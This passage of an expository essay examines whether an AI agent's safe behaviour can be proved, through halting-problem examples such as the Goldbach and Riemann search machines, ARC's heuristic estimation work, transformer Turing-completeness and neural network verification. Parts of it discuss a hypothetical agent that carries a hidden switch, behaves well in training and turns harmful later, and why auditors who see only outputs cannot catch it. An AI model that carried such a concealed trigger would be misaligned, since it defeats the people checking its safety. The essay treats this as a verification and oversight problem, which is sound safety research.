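Pérez-Acle's experiments suggest that long delays are also rare in programs that nobody designed. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% opened the safe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. In the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the problem is "adversarial, not typical".

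These figures exclude programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine, and any program like Antihydra would be among them. Random instructions are also a poor model of a trained policy.

Training differs from both engineering and random choice because it rewards a policy for what it does in training, regardless of whether anyone can prove anything about it. Two policies that act identically during training get the same score, even if one is easy to analyse and the other contains a process like the Collatz rule. Such processes can arise without anyone putting them there. People found Antihydra, which contains one, by going through small machines one by one. A large, messy network has far more room for such a process than Antihydra's six-state table.

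For such an accident to produce something like the Goldbach agent, the network would need to apply a rule repeatedly and carry the result from one action to the next. It would also need a condition on that result that switches its behaviour, and the new behaviour would have to be competent enough to do harm. An accidental switch seems more likely to produce nonsense. If this machinery never affects an action during training, it earns no reward. Even a real Collatz process might be harmless, because computers have confirmed that every starting number up to 2⁷¹ reaches 1, which covers every number that fits into 64 bits.

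A trained agent is therefore unlikely to go wrong by accidentally encoding an open conjecture. But proving that it will behave well can still be hard. A builder who waits until after training to seek a proof has to find one for whatever program training produced, and nothing in the process made that program easy to reason about. Builders who want a guarantee have to plan for it earlier, for example by limiting the actions available to the trained part and placing a monitor they can verify between it and the world.

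## What can be known without running the program to the end

Anyone who watches the Goldbach machine from outside learns only that it hasn't halted yet. Someone who can read its rule table, and has Leng's proof of what the table does, can stop studying the table and use what mathematicians know about primes to reason about whether the machine will halt.

Part (d) of the claim assumes that an auditor has only outputs. Without that assumption, the auditor of the Goldbach machine has to determine whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, instead of waiting for an unknown length of time.

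### Checks and partial proofs

Oliveira e Silva's search confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. For each number, it looked for the smallest prime that could be part of the sum, and for most numbers that prime was small. The first even number that needs a prime as large as 9,781 is 3,325,581,707,333,960,528.

Proofs reach further than any search, but so far only for statements weaker than Goldbach's conjecture. In 1973 Chen Jingrun proved that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. In 1975 Hugh Montgomery and Robert Vaughan proved that exceptions to the conjecture, if there are any, are rare, with at most C·N¹⁻ᶜ of them up to N for some positive constants C and c. G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood had derived a stronger bound in 1924, only slightly above √N, by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis.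 A proof of that hypothesis in November 2026, described below, turns their bound into a theorem. These results don't settle whether the machine halts, because a single exception would make it halt.

### How many prime pairs to expect

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln n of the whole numbers near n is prime. Near 4 × 10¹⁸, that is about one in 43. An even number n can be split into m and n − m in about n/2 ways. If the primality of m told us nothing about the primality of n − m, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)², or about 1 in 1,835. The expected number of prime pairs would then be

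n / (2 (ln n)²) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

The probability that every split fails is about e to the power of minus this number, or roughly e^(−10¹⁵). Written as a decimal, it starts with more than 400 trillion zeros. Larger even numbers have more expected pairs, so they are even less likely to fail. The chances for all of them add up to less than 2,000 times the chance for the next one, so including them hardly changes the result.

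Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only the record of 2 × 10¹⁸ passes, would give a 50% chance that the next 2 × 10¹⁸ tests will all pass.

But the independence assumption isn't quite right. If n is even and m is odd, n − m is odd too, which doubles the chance that both are prime. Divisibility by 3 also matters. If n isn't a multiple of 3, only a third of the values of m leave neither number divisible by 3, compared with four ninths under independence. If n is a multiple of 3, two thirds do. In 1923 Hardy and Littlewood combined the corrections for all primes into one formula, which multiplies the estimate by at least 1.32, and by 1.76 when n is a power of ten.

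| Even number | Pairs expected under independence | With the correction | Actual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 104 | 127 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,620 | 4,612 | 5,402 |
| 100,000,000 | 147,000 | 259,000 | 291,400 |

The corrected figures are still a little low, mainly because they use the density of primes near n, and primes are more common among smaller numbers.

The record of 9,781, the hardest case so far, is also about what chance would produce. For the least favoured even numbers near 3.3 × 10¹⁸, subtracting a small odd prime leaves a prime about once in 32 attempts. At that rate, the longest run of failures among the 1.7 × 10¹⁸ even numbers up to that point should be about 1,300 primes. The actual longest run was 1,204, covering every odd prime below 9,781.

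None of this can exclude a connection that nobody has noticed. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, distinguish uncertainty due to chance from the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate. The figure e^(−10¹⁵) measures only chance. In their example, one of any two neighbouring numbers x and x + 1 is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair in which both are prime, but treating their primality as independent predicts infinitely many. The simple calculation for Goldbach fails in a similar way on odd numbers. It predicts about 10¹⁵ prime pairs for an odd number near 4 × 10¹⁸, but such a number has at most one, because one of the two primes has to be 2.

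Almost all the remaining doubt about whether the Goldbach machine halts therefore comes from the possibility that the primes have some undiscovered structure. For some even number, that structure would have to eliminate all of the roughly 10¹⁵ pairs of primes expected to sum to it, despite having had no visible effect on the first 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers.

### Conjectures that passed long tests and failed

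Mathematicians have reason to distrust long runs of successful checks. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Up to 10, for example, exactly half do (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8). C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and Minoru Tanaka later found that it first fails at 906,150,257. A program that checked one number every millisecond would run for ten and a half days before finding this counterexample and halting.

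Franz Mertens studied a similar count, which starts at 1, rises by 1 for each number that is a product of an even number of different primes, falls by 1 for each product of an odd number of different primes, and ignores numbers with a repeated prime factor. In 1897 he conjectured that the total up to n stays between −√n and √n for every n greater than 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 without finding a particular n that violates it. A search for a violation is therefore certain to halt, but it would have to go past 10¹⁶, because computers have confirmed the pattern up to there.

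The third example compares the number of primes up to x with the logarithmic integral li(x), a standard estimate of it. The estimate is too high for every x anyone has computed, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many x. Stanley Skewes showed in 1933, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that this first happens below about 10 to the power 10 to the power 10³⁴, now known as Skewes's number. Later work lowered this limit considerably.

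| Pattern | Holds up to | First fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | 906,150,256 | at 906,150,257 |
| Mertens's conjecture | at least 10¹⁶ | somewhere beyond that |
| li(x) exceeds the number of primes up to x | at least 10¹⁹ | before about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |

Relying on the checks alone would have led to the wrong conclusion each time, but a probabilistic estimate gives reason for doubt. If each number were equally likely to have an even or an odd number of prime factors, the balance that Pólya studied would behave like a series of coin flips. After n flips, the lead is typically around √n and keeps changing sides. The actual balance leans towards odd, but only by about as much as it fluctuates, so sooner or later a fluctuation overcomes the lean. Similarly, about 61% of numbers contribute to Mertens's total. With random signs, the total would typically be around 0.78√n and would repeatedly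 exceed √n. The error in li(x) also leans in one direction by about as much as it fluctuates.

Goldbach's conjecture has a much larger margin. The expected number of prime pairs that sum to an even number near 4 × 10¹⁸ is at least 1.4 × 10¹⁵. If the pairs behaved like independent events, the count would typically vary by about the square root of that, or 37 million. A count of zero would then be a shortfall of 37 million times the usual variation, and this ratio grows with n. The historical failures are a good reason not to trust the search up to 4 × 10¹⁸ by itself, but they are weak evidence against the estimate.

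### Extending such estimates to neural networks

The estimates for Antihydra's random walk and for Goldbach both rely on treating quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a relation. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. In a rough sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, they judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures.

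Christiano and colleagues want to turn the practice into an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would always return a best guess and revise it when given a new argument, whereas a proof checker returns no verdict unless it accepts a proof. The estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and estimates should agree with whatever has been proved and be unaffected by repeated or irrelevant arguments. When no argument connects two quantities, the estimator should estimate their product by multiplying their estimates. In 2022 the group knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further property, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

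Estimating how often a logic circuit returns 1 is hard without running it on every input. For example, one circuit with three input bits returns 1 for two of the eight possible inputs, or 25%. Treating all its gates as independent gives an estimate of 30/64, or 47%, which is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

Suppose an auditor is comparing two circuits, one that fails on a fraction 2⁻²⁵⁶ of its inputs and another that fails on 2⁻⁵¹². Telling them apart by random testing would take about 2²⁵⁶ tests. An estimate based on how the circuits work might distinguish them quickly, without observing any failures.

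Whether estimates of this kind can always succeed depends on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by Christiano, Neyman and Xu, turns this idea into a precise conjecture. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on explaining neural networks.

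The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n-bit strings into 3n-bit strings and never give two inputs the same output. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. About 2ⁿ of them would be expected to do so, and the chance that none did would be about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 50, that is roughly e^(−10¹⁵), the same as the Goldbach estimate.

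Some circuits avoid every such output for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit. The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a reason that someone can write down briefly and a computer can check quickly. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice must make the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice may do so. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true statement of the form "this logical formula has no solution" has a short proof. Most computer scientists doubt that. With 99%, the program may accept some circuits by mistake, so the advice only needs to be good evidence rather than proof.

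A trained neural network also shows a surprising regularity, because it performs well on its training data and a random network almost certainly wouldn't. If every surprising regularity has a reason, someone who knew the reason for the network's performance could estimate how it behaves on inputs nobody has tried. *refuting NCP*, a set of notes, argues that this principle probably holds for many compressible systems but not in general. ARC itself still treats the principle as a belief, not a theorem.

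The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that uses a simple network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs. The algorithm follows the statistics of the inputs through the network layer by layer. Averaged over networks with random weights, it needs less computation than testing random inputs to reach the same accuracy. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, reports that methods using a network's internals also beat plain random sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

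ARC's rule for such methods is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Its example uses the count of prime factors from Pólya's conjecture. Suppose someone wants to estimate how many more numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even count than an odd one, and in a test of 1,000 numbers the difference is 20. Sampling extends this 2% surplus to all of the roughly one billion numbers. ARC's estimator includes the surplus of 20 but treats the rest as balanced, unless someone supplies a reason not to.

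For trained networks, however, the reasons are missing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and feeding it into an estimator. *Returning to ARC*, by the centre's executive director, observes that nobody can analyse GPT-5.6's mechanism to predict how often it solves randomly generated maths problems; one has to run it and count. The essay gives a below 50% chance that explanations for networks will be practical to find, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time.

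Reading a program may also reveal nothing useful. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its outputs. An auditor who had every line of such a program would still be in the position that part (d) describes. ARC therefore wants to watch a network while it trains and record structure as it forms. The Goldbach machine doesn't need this precaution because its author published a table that people could understand and verify.

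### The Riemann machines

A proof leaves no chance for undiscovered structure to overturn the answer. In November 2026 one settled the future of several machines at once.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to nearly all complex numbers s. The function is zero at the negative even integers. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the primes can be spaced.

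This doesn't look like something to check one whole number at a time, but *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes equivalent statements that allow it. One comes from Jeffrey Lagarias. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if

σ(n) < Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln(Hₙ)

for every n greater than 1. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is 28.3. A machine can work through the values of n and halt at the first one that breaks the inequality.

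Yedidia and Aaronson built a machine with 5,372 states that tests a different inequality, also equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. According to bbchallenge, Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear reduced the number of states to 744 in 2016, Joseph Shunia to 120 in September 2026, and Google DeepMind to 95 the following month. Each machine halts only if the hypothesis is false. Computers have confirmed the hypothesis for the first ten trillion zeros, but that does not settle whether the machines halt.

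On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which generalize the zeta function and appear in Hardy and Littlewood's work on Goldbach's conjecture. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Claude's attempts to write it for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages.

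Nobody had to read those pages to check the result. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language's main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. They confirmed that:

- the library's formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one, which experts had vetted before;
- the code compiles, as dozens of people reported;
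- the theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement, according to two independent comparison tools;
- several separately written programs accept every step of the proof.

The last check used an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere with the check. Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false proof.

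*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records another check of all 175,187 files, which found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that passed the same kinds of check.

The Riemann machines therefore never halt, provided their tables do what their designers intended. No run of any length could have shown this. The proof also covers all the machines, whatever their size, speed or method of calculation, because it concerns the question they share.

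Checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim matters as much as checking the steps of its proof. Karazoupis demonstrated this with a misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 20 from 6 gives 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equation with this truncated subtraction, so the pair 3 + 3 counts as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six proof checkers correctly accepted the resulting theorem, which is true but is not Goldbach's conjecture. In a separate test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the correct sum for only one. The definition of harm in a proof that an agent is safe needs the same scrutiny.

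The Riemann proof also shows that we can be certain a result is true without understanding why. The mathematician Maksym Radziwill told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) likewise notes that the checks establish the result without explaining it. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a particular machine halts. But a proof about one machine's table doesn't automatically carry over to another's, so a builder who plans to change the machine would benefit from an explanation that might show which changes are harmless.

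### Fermat's Last Theorem

A much older machine has a similar history. According to bbchallenge, James Randels's 1965 doctoral dissertation *Studies in Turing Machines* contains a flowchart for a machine with fewer than 400 states that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ when k is greater than 2. Nobody knew whether the machine would halt until Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of the theorem showed that it never does. In October 2026 Charlie Reams published a version with 90 states.

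This search also shows why a proof is worth having even when an estimate is available. For k = 3, a number near s is a perfect cube with probability about 1/(3s^(2/3)). If the sums a³ + b³ behaved like random numbers of their size, adding up these probabilities for all pairs up to N would give about 0.3 ln N expected solutions. That is about four when N is a million, and the total grows without limit, so under the presumption of independence a search among cubes is certain to succeed eventually. In fact, Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are no solutions. The estimate is wrong because it leaves out structure in the equation. For fourth and higher powers, the expected number of solutions stays finite, and the estimate favors the correct answer.

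For cubes, the error would also have been hard to notice from a search, because a search expected to find four solutions will find none about 2% of the time by chance. The Goldbach estimate has far more support, because the number of prime pairs has matched it closely wherever anyone has counted.

### Machines that search for a contradiction in set theory

Proof also has limits, even for fairly small machines. Mathematicians can derive nearly all their results from ZFC, a standard list of axioms for set theory. A machine can generate every proof from these axioms, one after another, and halt if it finds a contradiction. It runs forever if and only if ZFC is consistent.

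In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A proof in ZFC that the machine never halts would amount to a proof that ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does.

Yedidia and Aaronson gave the first explicit machine that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove runs forever. It has 7,910 states and uses a statement about graphs by Harvey Friedman. bbchallenge lists two smaller machines, one with 432 states by a contributor named Wade from August 2025 and one with 215 states by Vladimir Reshetnikov from October 2026. Elliot Glazer produced a computer-checked proof that the 215-state machine works as intended. That machine's table takes about 4,195 bits, or 524 bytes, to describe.

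This also limits which busy beaver numbers ZFC can determine. Suppose ZFC could prove that BB(215) equals some number k. It could also prove that Reshetnikov's machine is still running after k steps, since that is a finite calculation. Together, these would prove that the machine never halts, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. ZFC therefore cannot determine BB(215), or BB(n) for any larger n. It can determine BB(5), because the proof of that value needs nothing stronger, so it first fails somewhere from 6 to 215 states. Dos Santos and colleagues cite Aaronson's conjecture that ZFC's close relative ZF already fails at 20. They also raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that six-state cryptids such as Antihydra lie near the limit, because John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can solve a general class of Collatz-like problems. However, Conway's result doesn't show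 that any particular machine is beyond proof.

Reshetnikov's machine is therefore an example of part (a) of the claim in its stronger sense, because if the standard axioms are consistent, no proof from them can determine what it does.

Few mathematicians doubt that the machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC runs forever. Anyone who relies on a proof in ZFC already assumes that the axioms are consistent, because a contradiction would let them prove every statement, true or false. If we add the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, the proof that the machine never halts takes one line. But the stronger theory, if it is consistent, cannot prove that a machine searching for a contradiction in its own axioms runs forever.

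Goldbach's conjecture might also be impossible to prove or refute in ZFC, but a proof of this would show that the conjecture is true and that the Goldbach machine runs forever. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and a finite calculation checking that number would refute the conjecture in ZFC.

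## How a trained network differs from these machines

The Goldbach machine can run forever and use as much tape as it needs. A trained network can do neither by itself, so theorems about Turing machines don't apply to it directly. The theorems fit an agent better, whose software runs the network repeatedly and may let it write to files.

### One pass always ends

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with 0. The layers and weights stay the same, so the number of operations depends only on the length of the input. A language model that uses all its weights needs roughly two operations per weight to process each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion weights therefore performs about 140 billion operations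 per token, whether the user asks for the sum of 2 and 2 or for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

A single pass therefore always ends, and it can't carry out an open-ended search because it stops after the same amount of work even if it has found nothing. Questions about long-run behavior arise only when the output goes back in as input. This happens whenever a language model writes text, because the software adds each new token to the context and runs the network again. Chat services cut the text off at some length, but an agent can continue for days.

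### Memory and repetition

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size set of stored numbers after each one. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a network with D such numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. A network with 64 numbers of 16 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ states.

Most current language models are transformers, whose memory is the text in their context window. If the window holds K tokens from a vocabulary of size T, there are about Tᴷ possible contexts.

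| System | Possible states of memory |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network with 64 units of 16 bits | about 10^308 |
| GPT-3, with 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 | about 10^9,628 |
| Language model with a million tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 | about 10^5,301,030 |
| Computer with a one-terabyte disk | about 10^2,400,000,000,000 |

If the model always outputs the most likely token and drops the oldest token when the window is full, each context determines the next. The model then behaves like one of Moore's finite machines, with contexts as the states, so its text must eventually repeat.

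A toy model makes this easy to see. Its vocabulary is 0 and 1, its window holds three tokens, and it writes 1 if the window contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Its eight full contexts form four separate cycles:

- 000 leads to itself.
- 111 leads to itself.
- 010 leads to 101, which leads back to 010.
- 001 leads to 011, 110, 100 and back to 001.

The list shows that the model will never write three 1s in a row if it starts from 001. Every question about the long-run behaviour of a model that has a finite window and chooses tokens deterministically is decidable by the same method.

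For a real model, the list is far too long. Most of the 10^5,301,030 contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that only about T·bᴷ⁻¹ are valid language, where b is the small number of tokens that can sensibly follow any given text. Even with b = 10, that leaves 10^1,000,004 contexts for a million-token window.

A question can also be decidable and still be open. A memory of 1,024 bits can hold four 250-bit numbers, which is enough to search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture up to about 10⁷⁵ by trial division. The four numbers are the even number, one of the two numbers that add up to it, the trial divisor and the remainder. The search must end, so whether it finds a counterexample is decidable, but nobody has proved that it won't.

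### When the model chooses at random

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The states are again the contexts. For GPT-3, a full table of the chain would have about 10^9,632 non-zero entries, whereas training used 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

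The usual formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities gives every token a positive chance. If the software keeps generating and ignores any token that marks the end of the text, every finite string eventually appears with probability 1, because the chance that it comes next never falls below some fixed positive number. Since this is true of every such model and every string, it is more useful to ask how often a string will appear than whether it ever will. For example, a sentence of 20 tokens, each with a chance of one in a million, has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰ at any given point.

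Suppose the toy model writes the wrong token 1% of the time. Starting from 001, it now reaches 111 after about 700 tokens on average, and in the long run one context in eight is 111. With an error rate of one in a million, the average wait grows to about 7 million tokens, but the long-run share is still one in eight. So an auditor can't tell from the long-run share whether the first 111 will come during a deployment or long after it.

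The long-run shares are the same for every starting context if the chain can get from every context to every other and its returns to a context aren't restricted to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states these conditions for models that use a fixed number of previous tokens. The conditions don't determine how quickly the chain approaches those shares. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on a sequence of 40 binary digits and varied its temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable as it increases. The chain settled after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and about 300 at 1, but it hadn't settled after a million at 0.2.

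The paper also proves a general bound on how far the chain can be from its long-run shares. The bound is multiplied by 1 − 2ε every K tokens, where ε is the smallest chance of getting from one full context to another in K tokens. The chances of reaching the different contexts add up to 1, so ε can't be larger than 1 divided by the number of contexts. For a million-token window, the bound hardly changes during the first 10^5,301,030 tokens, so it gives no useful guarantee about a real deployment.

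Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before drawing. With top-k sampling, they keep only the k most likely tokens. With top-p sampling, they add tokens in order of probability until the total reaches p, and discard the rest. If the toy model has an error rate of 1% and uses top-p sampling with p = 0.95, the correct token's probability of 0.99 already exceeds p, so the wrong token is always discarded. This restores the four separate cycles, so a model that starts from 001 never reaches 111.

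With truncation, whether a model will ever produce a given string is therefore a real question again, and the answer can depend on the prompt. To show that a string never appears, an auditor has to consider every context the model could reach. Amer and colleagues warn against assuming that a model with unlimited memory can produce every string. Their theorem about guards that never make mistakes needs that assumption, so anyone who applies the theorem to a particular model has to justify the assumption first.

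Most software doesn't draw truly at random. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, which computes its numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the seed is fixed, the whole system is deterministic, and if its memory, including the generator's state, is finite, the system must eventually repeat itself.

### How unlimited memory comes back

Several well-known theorems seem to contradict this picture. They show that neural networks are Turing-complete, meaning that for every Turing machine some network can carry out the same computation. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this for recurrent networks in the early 1990s. Their construction stores the tape in the digits of a number. For example, 0.1011 can stand for the cells to the left of the head, nearest cell first. Dividing by 10 and adding 0.1 gives 0.11011, which puts another 1 next to the head. Multiplying by 10 and dropping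 the whole part removes it.

Each extra cell takes another digit, so the proof needs numbers of unlimited precision. To test even numbers beyond 4 × 10¹⁸, the Goldbach machine needs more than 4 × 10¹⁸ cells. A network storing them this way would need about half an exabyte for the digits alone, whereas a 16-bit number can hold 16 cells.

Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinković proved a similar theorem for transformers, and William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later proved one for the type used in language models. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, did so without increasing the precision or the number of weights. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position: The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, compare what these and other proofs assume:

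| Proof | Length of the context window | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez, Barceló and Marinković | the input plus all tokens written so far | unlimited |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | the input plus all tokens written so far | proportional to the logarithm of that length |
| Li and Wang | as much memory as the computation uses | fixed |

Precision is the smaller problem. If it grows like the logarithm of the text's length, a billion tokens need about 30 bits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) reduces the requirement to a precision that grows like the logarithm of a logarithm, which is about six bits for 10¹⁸ steps, up to a constant factor.

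The length of the window is a harder limit to overcome. Li and Wang use the window as a queue: the network reads the oldest symbol and adds a new one at the end. The window has to grow with the memory the computation needs, though not with its running time. If each token holds one cell of tape, a million-token window lets the Goldbach machine test even numbers only up to about a million. Cui and colleagues therefore argue that such theorems describe a family of ever larger models. A company, by contrast, deploys a single model with a fixed window.

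What that model can compute depends on how the surrounding software handles text that no longer fits in its context window. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI can replace older text with a summary. Cui and colleagues prove that a system whose only memory is these summaries is only as powerful as a machine with a fixed amount of memory. Such a system can't, in general, check whether two long strings are the same. If its choices are deterministic, it must eventually stop or repeat itself after it has read all its input.

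A queue makes the system more powerful. Suppose the network reads the front of a long text, and at each step the software removes the first token and adds the network's output to the end. With a window of only two tokens, this system can do everything a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the length of the input. The text can't grow, because the software removes one token for every token it adds. If the network can write two tokens at a time, the text can grow without limit and the system becomes Turing-complete.

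Agents can get the same power from files. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with fixed precision can correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. They build an agent from two such transformers, an external memory and a few simple tools. One transformer determines whether to continue, and the other looks up the next step of the Turing machine, which a tool writes to the memory. This agent can run any Turing machine. The precision it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, which is less than five bits for 27 states.

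Trained models are less reliable than these machines. Qiao and colleagues tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. On the longest ones, agents that did one operation at a time beat single models by 18 to 35 percentage points, but the agent based on GLM4.5-air got 216 of the expressions wrong. An agent with that error rate would soon make a mistake if it carried out the Goldbach machine's steps itself, since the machine takes 210 steps just to reach 8.

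An agent that can run code could much more easily write the 25-state table to a file and have an ordinary program run it without mistakes. Cui and colleagues note that a system with access to such a tool is Turing-complete whatever network it uses. Part (c) of the claim, that learned policies can be programs of this kind, is therefore true of many agents. However, this is little evidence about what training puts into the weights, because the open-ended computation is in a file or a running program. An auditor who can see the agent's tool calls can inspect it there.

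### Checking a network for every input

Someone who has a network's weights can try to prove that it behaves properly on every input in some range, instead of testing inputs one at a time. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for feedforward networks with ReLU units. A feedforward network passes its input through the layers once, and a ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A counterexample is quick to check, but every known method for finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case.

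The reason is that such a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let x, y and z be inputs between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One unit computes ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 1 if all three are false, violating the condition "x or y or z", and 0 otherwise. A condition containing "not x" uses 1 − x in place of x. The network adds up the violations of all conditions, plus x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total can reach 0 only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

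Practical networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. One set of test problems uses networks that give aircraft turn advice to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Every unit is either on or off, which allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per property and didn't finish all of them. The time limit in the 2025 competition for such tools was 116 seconds (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

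Current verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating with ranges. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −1 and 1. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds them. A method that tracks only these two ranges gives a range of −4 to 4 for the sum, although the sum equals 2x₁ and never exceeds 2. The calculated range always contains the true result, but it is too wide to confirm that the result stays at or below 3.

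The verifier can solve this by splitting the problem into four cases, treating positive and negative values of each input separately. The same range calculation then gives a maximum of 3 or less in each case. A verifier that keeps splitting can always reach an answer for a ReLU network given enough time, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

The winning tool in 2025, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition. It proved the property in 1,493 of them and found a counterexample in 1,082. The networks in the whole competition varied enormously in size:

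| Network | Weights | Size at 32 bits per weight | Property to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 1.1 kB | the system is stable |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 52 kB | the turn advice fits the situation |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | about 300 kB | tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 552 MB | changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

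The image properties concern small changes to a single picture, and none of the properties resembles "the agent does no harm". In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still give scalability and speed as the main points of comparison. Memory also limits scale. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of about 27 gigabytes on a single graphics processor, although the weights took up only four. Dividing the work between two processors halved the peak on each.

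A proof about the weights also has to account for how the hardware rounds numbers. Kaulen and colleagues report inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. A Turing machine doesn't have this problem because its rules involve no rounding.

### Proofs about unlimited time

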